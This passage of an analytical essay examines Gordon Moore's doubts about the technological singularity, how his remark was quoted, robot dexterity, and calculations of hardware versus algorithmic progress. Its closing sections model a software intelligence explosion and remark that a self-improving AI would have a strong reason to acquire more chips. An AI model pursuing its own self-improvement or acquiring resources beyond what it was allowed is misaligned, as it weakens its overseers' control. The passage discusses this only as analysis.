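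He sounded less hopeful about intelligence in general. In 2005 Engineer Live asked him whether computers would ever approach the processing power of the human brain. Moore thought they were "going in the wrong direction to do that". He said people had developed computers to solve problems in a particular way, and every attempt at artificial intelligence had fallen short. He thought that to achieve real human intelligence, engineers would have to study how the brain works and start again with a completely different approach.

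Moore made an exception for single abilities. He thought engineers could probably reproduce one part of human intelligence if they kept working on it, and he was intrigued by language. His example was using context to tell "to" from "two". Once computers could do this, he said, people could start to have intelligent conversations with them, which would dramatically change how people used computers.

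Part of this has held up. Computers did learn to handle language, and that changed how people use them. The field did take a different approach in software, using neural networks, which are loosely based on the brain and learn from examples. But these networks run on ordinary digital chips, and hardly any of the progress came from discovering how the brain works. Moore also expected language to be a separate skill, like chess, but models trained to predict text gained many other abilities, including writing programs, solving mathematical problems and answering questions about science.

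Moore was also reluctant to follow Kurzweil in extending his law beyond chips. When asked at the Computer History Museum in September 2005 whether it applied more widely, he said he had not "made the plots". In the 2015 interview with Courtland, he joked that he was happy to take credit for every exponential trend that people had named after him. But he said semiconductors had properties he did not see in many other places. When engineers make a transistor smaller, it works better, uses less power and becomes more reliable.

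Moore used to tell audiences that if cars had improved as fast as chips, they would get a million miles to the gallon and go several hundred thousand miles an hour. Someone in the audience pointed out that such a car would be two inches long and half an inch high, and not much good for getting to work. Moore did not connect this to robots himself, but the same objection applies to them. A transistor can do its job at almost any size, but a robot that handles human tools needs hands about as big as a person's and motors that exert real force. Shrinking can improve a robot's computer but does little for its arm, so progress in chips is no reason to expect equally fast progress in machines that work with their hands.

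Intel's management did not share all of Moore's doubts. HPCwire's *Intel CTO* (2009), published 15 months after the survey, reported that the company's technology chief, Justin Rattner, thought machines could ultimately match human intelligence. His view is compatible with Moore's, since Moore had allowed that machines might one day surpass people intellectually.

### Does an intelligence explosion need hands?

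Good's argument doesn't require the machine to have a body, only to be better than people at design. Wood (2008), in *Anticipating the singularity*, quotes Good's conclusion that the first such machine is "the last invention that man need ever make". This conclusion covers only inventing, so somebody or something still has to build what the machine invents.

With software, the distinction nearly disappears, because writing a better program is the same as making it. An AI that improves its own program needs computing time and electricity, both of which people already supply. It can run on existing chips and doesn't need to handle physical objects. If enough improvement is possible in software alone, the explosion could happen even if Moore's gap remains.

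In hardware, by contrast, physical experiments slow down design, as they did in Intel's long search for a new gate insulator. A more intelligent designer might have chosen better candidate materials or understood the results sooner, but would still have needed someone to deposit the layers and run the tests.

Suppose a new generation of chips takes 24 months, with 18 spent on thinking and 6 on physical work that nobody can hurry. A machine that thinks ten times as fast as the engineers would cut the 18 months to 1.8, and the total to 7.8. Even a machine that thinks a million times as fast would still need the six months of physical work, so new generations could arrive at most four times as often as before. That would be extraordinary progress, but Zorpette's description of the singularity has new generations of machines arriving in "weeks or days".

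The figures are invented, and a clever machine would also try to reduce the six months. It could simulate more and test less, or direct people to do the physical work, as a chief engineer usually does. Factories might help too, since chip plants already move and process wafers with specialised equipment that looks nothing like a hand. Machines therefore don't need human dexterity to help build their successors, but they do need a great deal of automation or human cooperation, and both take time to arrange.

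Computers have helped to design their successors for decades. In 1997 Gibbs asked Moore about a worry in the industry that design software could not keep up with the growing complexity of chips. Vinge had given the same problem as one reason the singularity might never come. Moore said Intel was doing better than it used to. Its 386 processor of the 1980s had taken "forever" to get right because the old methods no longer worked for a chip that complex, and the company had then invested heavily in better tools. At night its engineers' workstations worked together on large problems "like a huge parallel computer". This is a mild form of the feedback that Good described. It kept Moore's law going but did not shorten the time between chip generations, and people still made the important decisions.

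A more serious difficulty for Moore is that machines intellectually more capable than people could work on closing the gap themselves, by designing better motors, sensors and ways of controlling a hand. Good's argument applies to the design of robots as much as computers. To resist it, Moore would have to say that even a superior intellect would need a very long time to achieve dexterity. His appeal to evolution may have been meant to suggest this. But evolution works by trial and error over many generations, without planning ahead, so the time it took to produce a hand is weak evidence about how long a capable engineer would need.

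Manual skill is also hard to separate from intellect. Zorpette listed fine muscle control, along with pattern recognition, among the things that evolution has honed the brain to do especially well. A person threading a needle has to judge distances, sense how hard the fingers are pressing and correct each movement as it happens, and much of this is computation. A machine with better mechanical fingers but a poor controller would still be clumsy, so part of what Moore counted as a bodily gap is a gap in a kind of intelligence that people do not normally notice.

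Rodney Brooks, who builds robots, took the body as seriously as Moore did but reached a different conclusion. In his article for the same report, he named four abilities that a machine would need for general intelligence: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He said that all four might take ten years or a hundred. He also saw no reason why humanoid robots should not have agile legs and dexterous hands by the middle of the century. He expected machines to become intelligent gradually rather than in a single event, and doubted that they would have minds recognisably like ours before 2030.

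The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi argued in the report that a conscious machine would not need to interact with its surroundings, since people who dream are conscious while almost cut off from the world. They were writing about consciousness, which Good's argument does not require, and they left open whether a young child's mind can develop without such contact. Hawkins thought that intelligence comes largely from experience and training. If a machine must learn about the world by acting in it, its education will take time however fast it thinks. This is probably the best defence of Moore's intuition, because it makes a body necessary for becoming intelligent, not just something an intelligent machine would lack. Language models are evidence against the strong form of this defence, since they have learned a great deal about the world from text that people wrote.

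### Robot hands

Robots have become better at manual tasks since the survey. In November 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence reported that its robots could fold laundry in people's homes, assemble boxes and make espresso on a professional machine, after learning partly from their own mistakes. On some of the hardest tasks, this extra training more than doubled the rate at which the robots finished the work and roughly halved their failures. Engineers had found these jobs very hard to automate because cloth and cardboard bend differently every time. But folding laundry well does not show that a robot can pick up a wide range of new tasks with very little practice, as a six-year-old can.

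Brooks doubted that the usual training methods would give robots human dexterity. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argued that companies were teaching humanoid robots largely from videos of people at work, which leave out the sense of touch that human hands depend on. If he is right, robots will need much better sensors in their fingers, and a way to collect data from them, before they can match what Moore admired. Meanwhile, computers had easily passed Brooks's test for language. Machines' intellectual abilities have thus advanced faster than their manual ones, as Moore imagined in the last clause of his answer.

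Clumsy robots do not slow research done entirely on computers, but they would become an obstacle if AI systems had to build their own chip factories and power stations without human workers.

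## Why Moore's doubts were quoted and how much they prove

### How Moore's answer spread

An archived version of Wikipedia's *Technological singularity* lists prominent people who dispute that a singularity is plausible: Jeff Hawkins, John Holland, Jaron Lanier and Moore. It adds an explanation only for Moore, whose law is "often cited in support of the concept". Editors later added Steven Pinker, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and physicist Theodore Modis, and kept the remark about Moore's law. IEEE Spectrum's 2008 report had also highlighted Moore's connection to the law, ending a list of his companies and honours with "The Moore of Moore's Law."

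A contributor to The Daily Grail who doubted Kurzweil's claims about the pace of technology was less careful, and thought it "worth noting" that "Kevin Moore" was sceptical of an imminent singularity. The first name is wrong, but "imminent" fairly reflects Moore's qualification, "at least for a long time".

The Stanford student essay, which had changed Moore's "a long time" to never, also credited him with a point he had not made. Moore had said that human development involves a lot more than "just the intellectual capability", and his answer did not mention machines that improve themselves. The student wrote that a machine able to improve itself repeatedly "requires much more than" this, and put only Moore's phrase in quotation marks. Orange Pill Wiki's *Gordon Moore* opens the quotation marks earlier, at "requires", so the student's words appear as Moore's.

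After Moore died in March 2023, Future Timeline's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023)* (2023) printed his answer almost in full and called it "somewhat ironic" that he had doubted the singularity. The obituary had just quoted a member of Reddit's r/Singularity, a forum with more than 270,000 users, who said that Moore's law "practically gave rise to this community".

The same obituary left out the doubt Moore had expressed far more often. It said that his law could continue for the next 200 years, which would take 100 doublings. A chip that started with 100 billion transistors would then have about 10^41. Even if each transistor were a single silicon atom, they would fill a cube more than 13 kilometres across.

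### Was it an admission from the other side?

People give extra weight to a statement that goes against the speaker's own side. If the singularity depends on Moore's law, then Moore's doubt looks like such a statement. HPCwire noted that Kurzweil "commonly cites Moore's Law" in his arguments. Markoff (2016) went further in the New York Times, writing in *When Is the Singularity?* that the notion of the singularity "is predicated on Moore's Law".

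Markoff is largely right about the dates, since Vinge's 1993 forecast and Kurzweil's timetable both relied on hardware trends. But Good's argument for an intelligence explosion did not depend on them, and by 2008 Vinge had other reasons to expect a sudden change. Gizmodo quotes his reasons for thinking that a successful AI experiment might transform the world within hours. He pointed to how fast malicious software can spread, as the Slammer worm did across the internet in 2003, and drew an analogy with early humans, who could change things far faster than other animals.

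Moore did not side with Kurzweil to begin with, so his doubts were not an admission. He told Engineer Live that many people had applied his law to anything in the industry that grows exponentially, and he declined to say whether futurists were right to extend it beyond chips. Kurzweil would have been making an admission if he had said that his own curves were misleading. Vinge came closer to making an admission in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, where he called the singularity "not at all a sure thing", though he still thought it the most likely future that did not involve a catastrophe.

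Moore's statements about atoms can more fairly be called admissions, because he had co-founded a company whose business depended on the doubling and still kept saying in public that it would end. Yet many readers took these statements less seriously than his opinion of the singularity. When Moore gave the law another 10 to 15 years in 2007, javipas (2007) wrote on the technology site Slashdot, in *End of Moore's Law in 10-15 years?*, that he had predicted the end before, "and failed". One reader proposed a second law, that the first will only work for 10 to 15 more years, and a third, that those years are counted from whenever somebody quotes the second. Another cited Kurzweil's charts to argue that computing had been getting faster at a similar rate before chips existed and would continue to do so after them.

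The jokes had some basis, since several of the limits Moore expected had turned out to be wrong. But if that record is a reason to doubt his dates for the end of shrinking, it is at least as good a reason to doubt his "long time" before the singularity, because he knew a great deal about chips and had much less experience of AI.

People who expected a singularity could quote someone from Intel too. On 21 August 2008, about two months after the survey appeared, Intel (2008) announced that its technology chief, Justin Rattner, said the gap between humans and machines would close by 2050. Rattner's quoted words are weaker than the headline. He said there was "speculation" that technology might be approaching a point of faster acceleration and that machines "could even overtake humans in their ability to reason". Foresight Institute's *Meme that machine intelligence will surpass human intelligence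 gathers support* repeated a news report that Rattner supported Kurzweil's idea. Rattner ran Intel's research at the time, so he was closer to current work than Moore, but he was speaking at an event where the company promotes its technology. Even if a career at Intel made someone an authority on the singularity, the two men's opposing views would give little support to either side.

### What his opinion is worth

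Moore was modest about his expertise, even on chips. He told the Computer History Museum audience in 2005 that he had always been more comfortable with the manufacturing process and "never learned much about circuitry", according to Microprocessor Report. When someone asked how soon heat would become a limit again, he called himself "a little technically obsolete". He does not seem to have said explicitly that he was no expert on AI, but AI was further from his training than circuit design. Techdirt's *Interview With Gordon Moore* (2001) reports that he admitted he was not very good at predicting the future. In the same interview he explained why he had given money to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, so he was not hostile to all speculative ideas.

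Moore's reputation lasted longer than his day-to-day involvement in the technology. In Intel's transcript of the 2007 event, Gelsinger recalls that Moore summoned him when his team could not get enough working copies of a chip with 1.2 million transistors, and that he felt as if he was going to see God. Moore questioned the team about the experiments they had run. They felt they were "sort of pacifying the old man", because he had not been a practising technologist for years.

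Nordmann, the philosopher who criticised the singularity in IEEE Spectrum's report, thought experts were properly sceptical of extraordinary claims in their own disciplines but had to take a great deal on trust when working with people from other fields. He used this to explain why so few scientists challenged believers in the singularity. It applies just as well to experts who doubt the singularity. Moore could judge whether a carbon nanotube would replace a silicon transistor, but he had no comparable way of checking his feeling about intelligent machines.

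Self-interest does not explain Moore's doubts about the singularity, since a future that needed ever more computing would have been good for Intel. He also seems to have reached his view independently, because nobody else in the survey gave his argument about the human body. That argument proves little by itself, and he said he did not know why he felt as he did.

Moore had given reporters a better argument in March 2005. He said that human intelligence works in a dramatically different way from conventional computers, because the brain processes information "in a highly parallel and relatively sloppy" fashion. This was a reasonable point about the computers of the time. But neural networks also do enormous numbers of simple operations in parallel, and engineers have found that many of these operations can use very imprecise numbers. Chip makers could build hardware for this in ordinary silicon.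 The difference was real, but it did not stop computers from acquiring abilities that had seemed to need a brain.

A small calculation shows how far an opinion like this should move anyone. Suppose that a senior engineer in 2008 had an 80 per cent chance of doubting the singularity if it was not coming, and a 60 per cent chance if it was. Someone who had thought the chances were even should then lower them, on hearing Moore's answer, to

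0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.8) ≈ 43 per cent.

Someone who met the answer on five websites and took it for five separate opinions would go down to

0.6^5 ÷ (0.6^5 + 0.8^5) ≈ 19 per cent.

The percentages are invented, but Moore's answer should probably have little effect whichever figures one picks, because most engineers of his generation would have been doubtful either way. The second mistake is easy to make because an encyclopaedia, a student essay and an obituary can all quote the same answer that Moore gave to a single magazine.

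### Four different claims

Moore's remarks about atoms and about the singularity are easy to conflate. The Stanford essay quotes him from 2005 on "the nature of exponentials" and then cites his 2008 answer, as though both were about the same limit on AI. An argument from his remarks about atoms to a conclusion about the singularity needs two further claims.

| Claim | Moore's view | What it takes to get there from the claim above |
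|---|---|---|
| Transistors will stop shrinking | Yes, because matter is made of atoms | |
| Computing power will stop growing | Not at the same time | Larger chips, better designs and more machines bring no further gains |
| AI will stop improving | He never said so | Better methods and more data cannot make up for the missing hardware |
| There will be no intelligence explosion | Probably none for a long time | AI stops improving before it becomes good at designing AI |

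Moore made the first claim many times. He denied that the second follows from it when he told Engineer Live that reaching a fundamental limit is "not the end of the progress". On the third, he expected computers to learn to hold a conversation. He came close to the fourth in 2008, but he argued from the human body, not from the other three claims.

The last step in the table is the strongest. If AI stalls while it is still poor at research, nothing can set off the intelligence explosion Good described. But the fourth claim could be true without the third. Hawkins and Brooks both expected machines to become very intelligent without such an explosion, so AI that keeps improving does not prove Moore wrong about the singularity.

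Markoff went from the first claim to the third in three sentences. He wrote that transistors would soon consist of handfuls of atoms, and that this was "further evidence that there will be no quick path to thinking machines". His other evidence included AI's history of broken promises. The New York Times itself had reported in 1958 that the Navy expected to build a thinking machine in about a year for $100,000. That history was a good reason to distrust confident predictions of when thinking machines would arrive, but it was unrelated to the size of transistors.

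### Nordmann and Vinge on extrapolation

Nordmann had made a more careful case in 2008. He began by denying that technology was speeding up. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, antibiotics and the computer, and in her lifetime child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought the changes in his own lifetime had mattered much less. He granted that productivity had risen sharply after about 1750, but attributed this to the spread of capitalism and warned against treating economic growth as a measure of technology.

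This is the weaker half of Nordmann's article. The result depends on which inventions one counts, and a reader replied in a comment with a list of changes since 1957, from heart pacemakers to the Global Positioning System. The same reader pointed out that a singularity requires enough computing power to produce an AI that improves itself, which Nordmann had hardly discussed, and does not require acceleration in the past.

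His second argument holds even if technology has been accelerating. He thought Moore's law had held partly because the semiconductor industry adopted it as a plan and spent vast sums on meeting it. A trend that people work to maintain may not continue in a field where nobody has such a plan or knows how to carry it out. Chip engineers had also never denied that their trend would meet physical limits. He complained that believers in the singularity extended it indefinitely and then applied the same curve to biology and the study of the mind. This is a little unfair to Kurzweil, who expected Moore's law itself to end by 2019, but it does describe what he did with the curve afterwards.

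Nordmann's best example was the connection between brains and computers. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits a minute by thought, and by 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that such links would be as fast as speech by 2020. Two measurements, however, are compatible with very different futures. If the rate kept rising by 38 bits every four years, it would reach 173 bits a minute in 2020, or about 22 letters. If it kept multiplying by 20 every four years, it would reach

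40 × 20^3.5 ≈ 1.4 million bits a minute,

or nearly 180,000 letters, which is far faster than anyone can speak. The data don't show which curve to use. Nordmann added that the extrapolation ignored the practical limit, which was how hard people had to concentrate to send each bit.

He made a related point about chips that analyse blood. They can take many more measurements from a single drop than older methods, but doctors already had more data than they could use. Without advances in physiology and pathology, extra measurements would not lead to earlier diagnoses. Similarly, the objection to Moore's law as an argument for the singularity is that faster chips help AI only as far as somebody knows how to use them.

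Vinge replied in the last article of the report. He agreed that anyone who uses trends for outright forecasts is likely to be embarrassed, and claimed only that two trends made a singularity possible. One was life's very long tendency towards greater complexity, which people had continued by building tools for thinking. The other was the exponential improvement of hardware. He thought Moore's law could continue for some time if buyers kept wanting better hardware, which they would as long as programmers found good uses for it. Moore expected the law to end for technical reasons, while Vinge was more concerned with demand.

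Vinge also borrowed an image from the economist Robin Hanson that does not depend on chips. It pictures the tasks that only people can do as a continent, which machines had flooded until only an archipelago was left by the end of the twentieth century. Vinge asked whether any of the islands was safe. Since then, machines have become able to do much of conversation and programming. But the image is still an extrapolation, because machines that can do the easier tasks may never be able to do the hardest ones.

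His reply defends the possibility of a singularity, but it gives less support to his date. In the same article he stood by his 1993 statement that he would be surprised if the singularity had not happened by 2030, a forecast he had based largely on the hardware trend. If trends cannot support forecasts, he needed another reason for choosing 2030, and neither the growth of complexity nor Hanson's archipelago implies a particular year.

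Kurzweil told eWeek that Moore's law "was not the first but the fifth paradigm" of growth in computing, so he expected a sixth to follow when silicon reached its limits. Moore doubted that any of the candidates could replace silicon chips, because each would have to connect billions of devices before it could compete. Moore had the stronger argument about materials, but progress in AI did not require a successor to silicon.

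### How much AI owes to smaller transistors

AI improves when developers use more computing power and when they find better ways to train and run models, which give the same result with less computing. The second kind of improvement is called algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates it at about sixfold a year, so a given level of ability needs about a sixth as much computing as it did a year earlier.

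Moore's law is slow by comparison. Doubling every two years means growing 2^(1/2), or 1.41-fold, a year. If both trends continue, the computing that developers can effectively use grows by 6 × 1.41 ≈ 8.5-fold a year, leaving aside what they gain by spending more. If only algorithms keep improving, it grows sixfold a year.

| Hardware | Algorithms | Combined gain per year | Years to a thousandfold gain |
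|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every two years | Sixfold a year | 8.5-fold | 3.2 |
| Stops improving | Sixfold a year | 6-fold | 3.9 |
| Stops improving | Slow to threefold a year | 3-fold | 6.3 |
| Doubles every two years | Stop improving | 1.41-fold | 19.9 |

On these figures, a complete end to Moore's law would delay a thousandfold gain by less than eight months, while an end to algorithmic progress would delay it by more than 16 years. If developers also doubled their number of chips every year, the first two rows would rise to 17-fold and 12-fold, still a factor of 1.41 apart. But those chips would be harder to pay for if each new generation no longer gave more computing for the money.

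*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of overall AI progress, and that larger training runs and more spending on data account for the rest. Developers can enlarge a training run by buying more chips or using better ones, so smaller transistors explain only part of that remainder.

The table's second row assumes that algorithms would improve just as fast without better hardware, which is doubtful. Researchers find better methods by training many models and comparing them, so *My picture of the present in AI* counts computing for experiments as one of the inputs to algorithmic progress. The third row is therefore more cautious and assumes that the yearly gain from algorithms would halve if chips stopped improving. Nobody knows whether the true effect would be larger or smaller. Even with that halving, AI would gain more in a year than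 Moore's law alone delivers in three.

The years since Markoff's article are a rough test of whether AI slows down when chips do. Chip density grew more slowly, as he expected, and TSMC's latest process increased it by only 15 per cent on mixed chips. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI abilities rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful answers. Epoch AI puts the advance since the first reasoning model at 14 index points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

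This counts strongly against Markoff's inference. AI progress sped up while growth in transistor density was slowing, so the approach of the atomic limit was poor evidence that progress towards thinking machines would be slow. This does not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more hardware, because reasoning models use a lot of computing for each answer and developers were buying far more chips.

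### An explosion with and without better chips

There is one version of the intelligence explosion that Moore's argument about atoms does refute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, described it in 1996. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years while people design them. Once AI systems of human ability take over the work, they run on the faster machines, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total time for all the doublings is

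24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + … = 48 months,

after which computing power would be infinite. Matter made of atoms cannot provide infinitely many doublings, so this cannot happen.

The atomic limit keeps computer speed from becoming infinite but hardly changes the timing. If there were room for only ten more doublings, computers would reach their maximum, 1,024 times their original speed, after 48 × (1 − 1/1,024) months, about a day and a half short of four years. The first few doublings take up most of that time, long before atoms become an obstacle. Factories would slow the later doublings far more than this simple sum allows, but that limit concerns how quickly people or machines can build things, which Moore's argument about the size of atoms does not address.

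An explosion in software does not need smaller transistors. If each round of improvement makes the next one quicker, progress speeds up even on a fixed stock of chips. If the difficulty of finding good ideas grows faster than the AI's ability to find them, each round takes longer and there is no explosion. Moore's work on chips gave him no special knowledge of which is true.

Hardware could still limit how fast an AI improves itself. If an AI can think of a thousand promising changes to its own design but has enough chips to test only ten a month, more intelligence would help mainly by letting it choose better changes to test. The AI would have a strong reason to get more chips.
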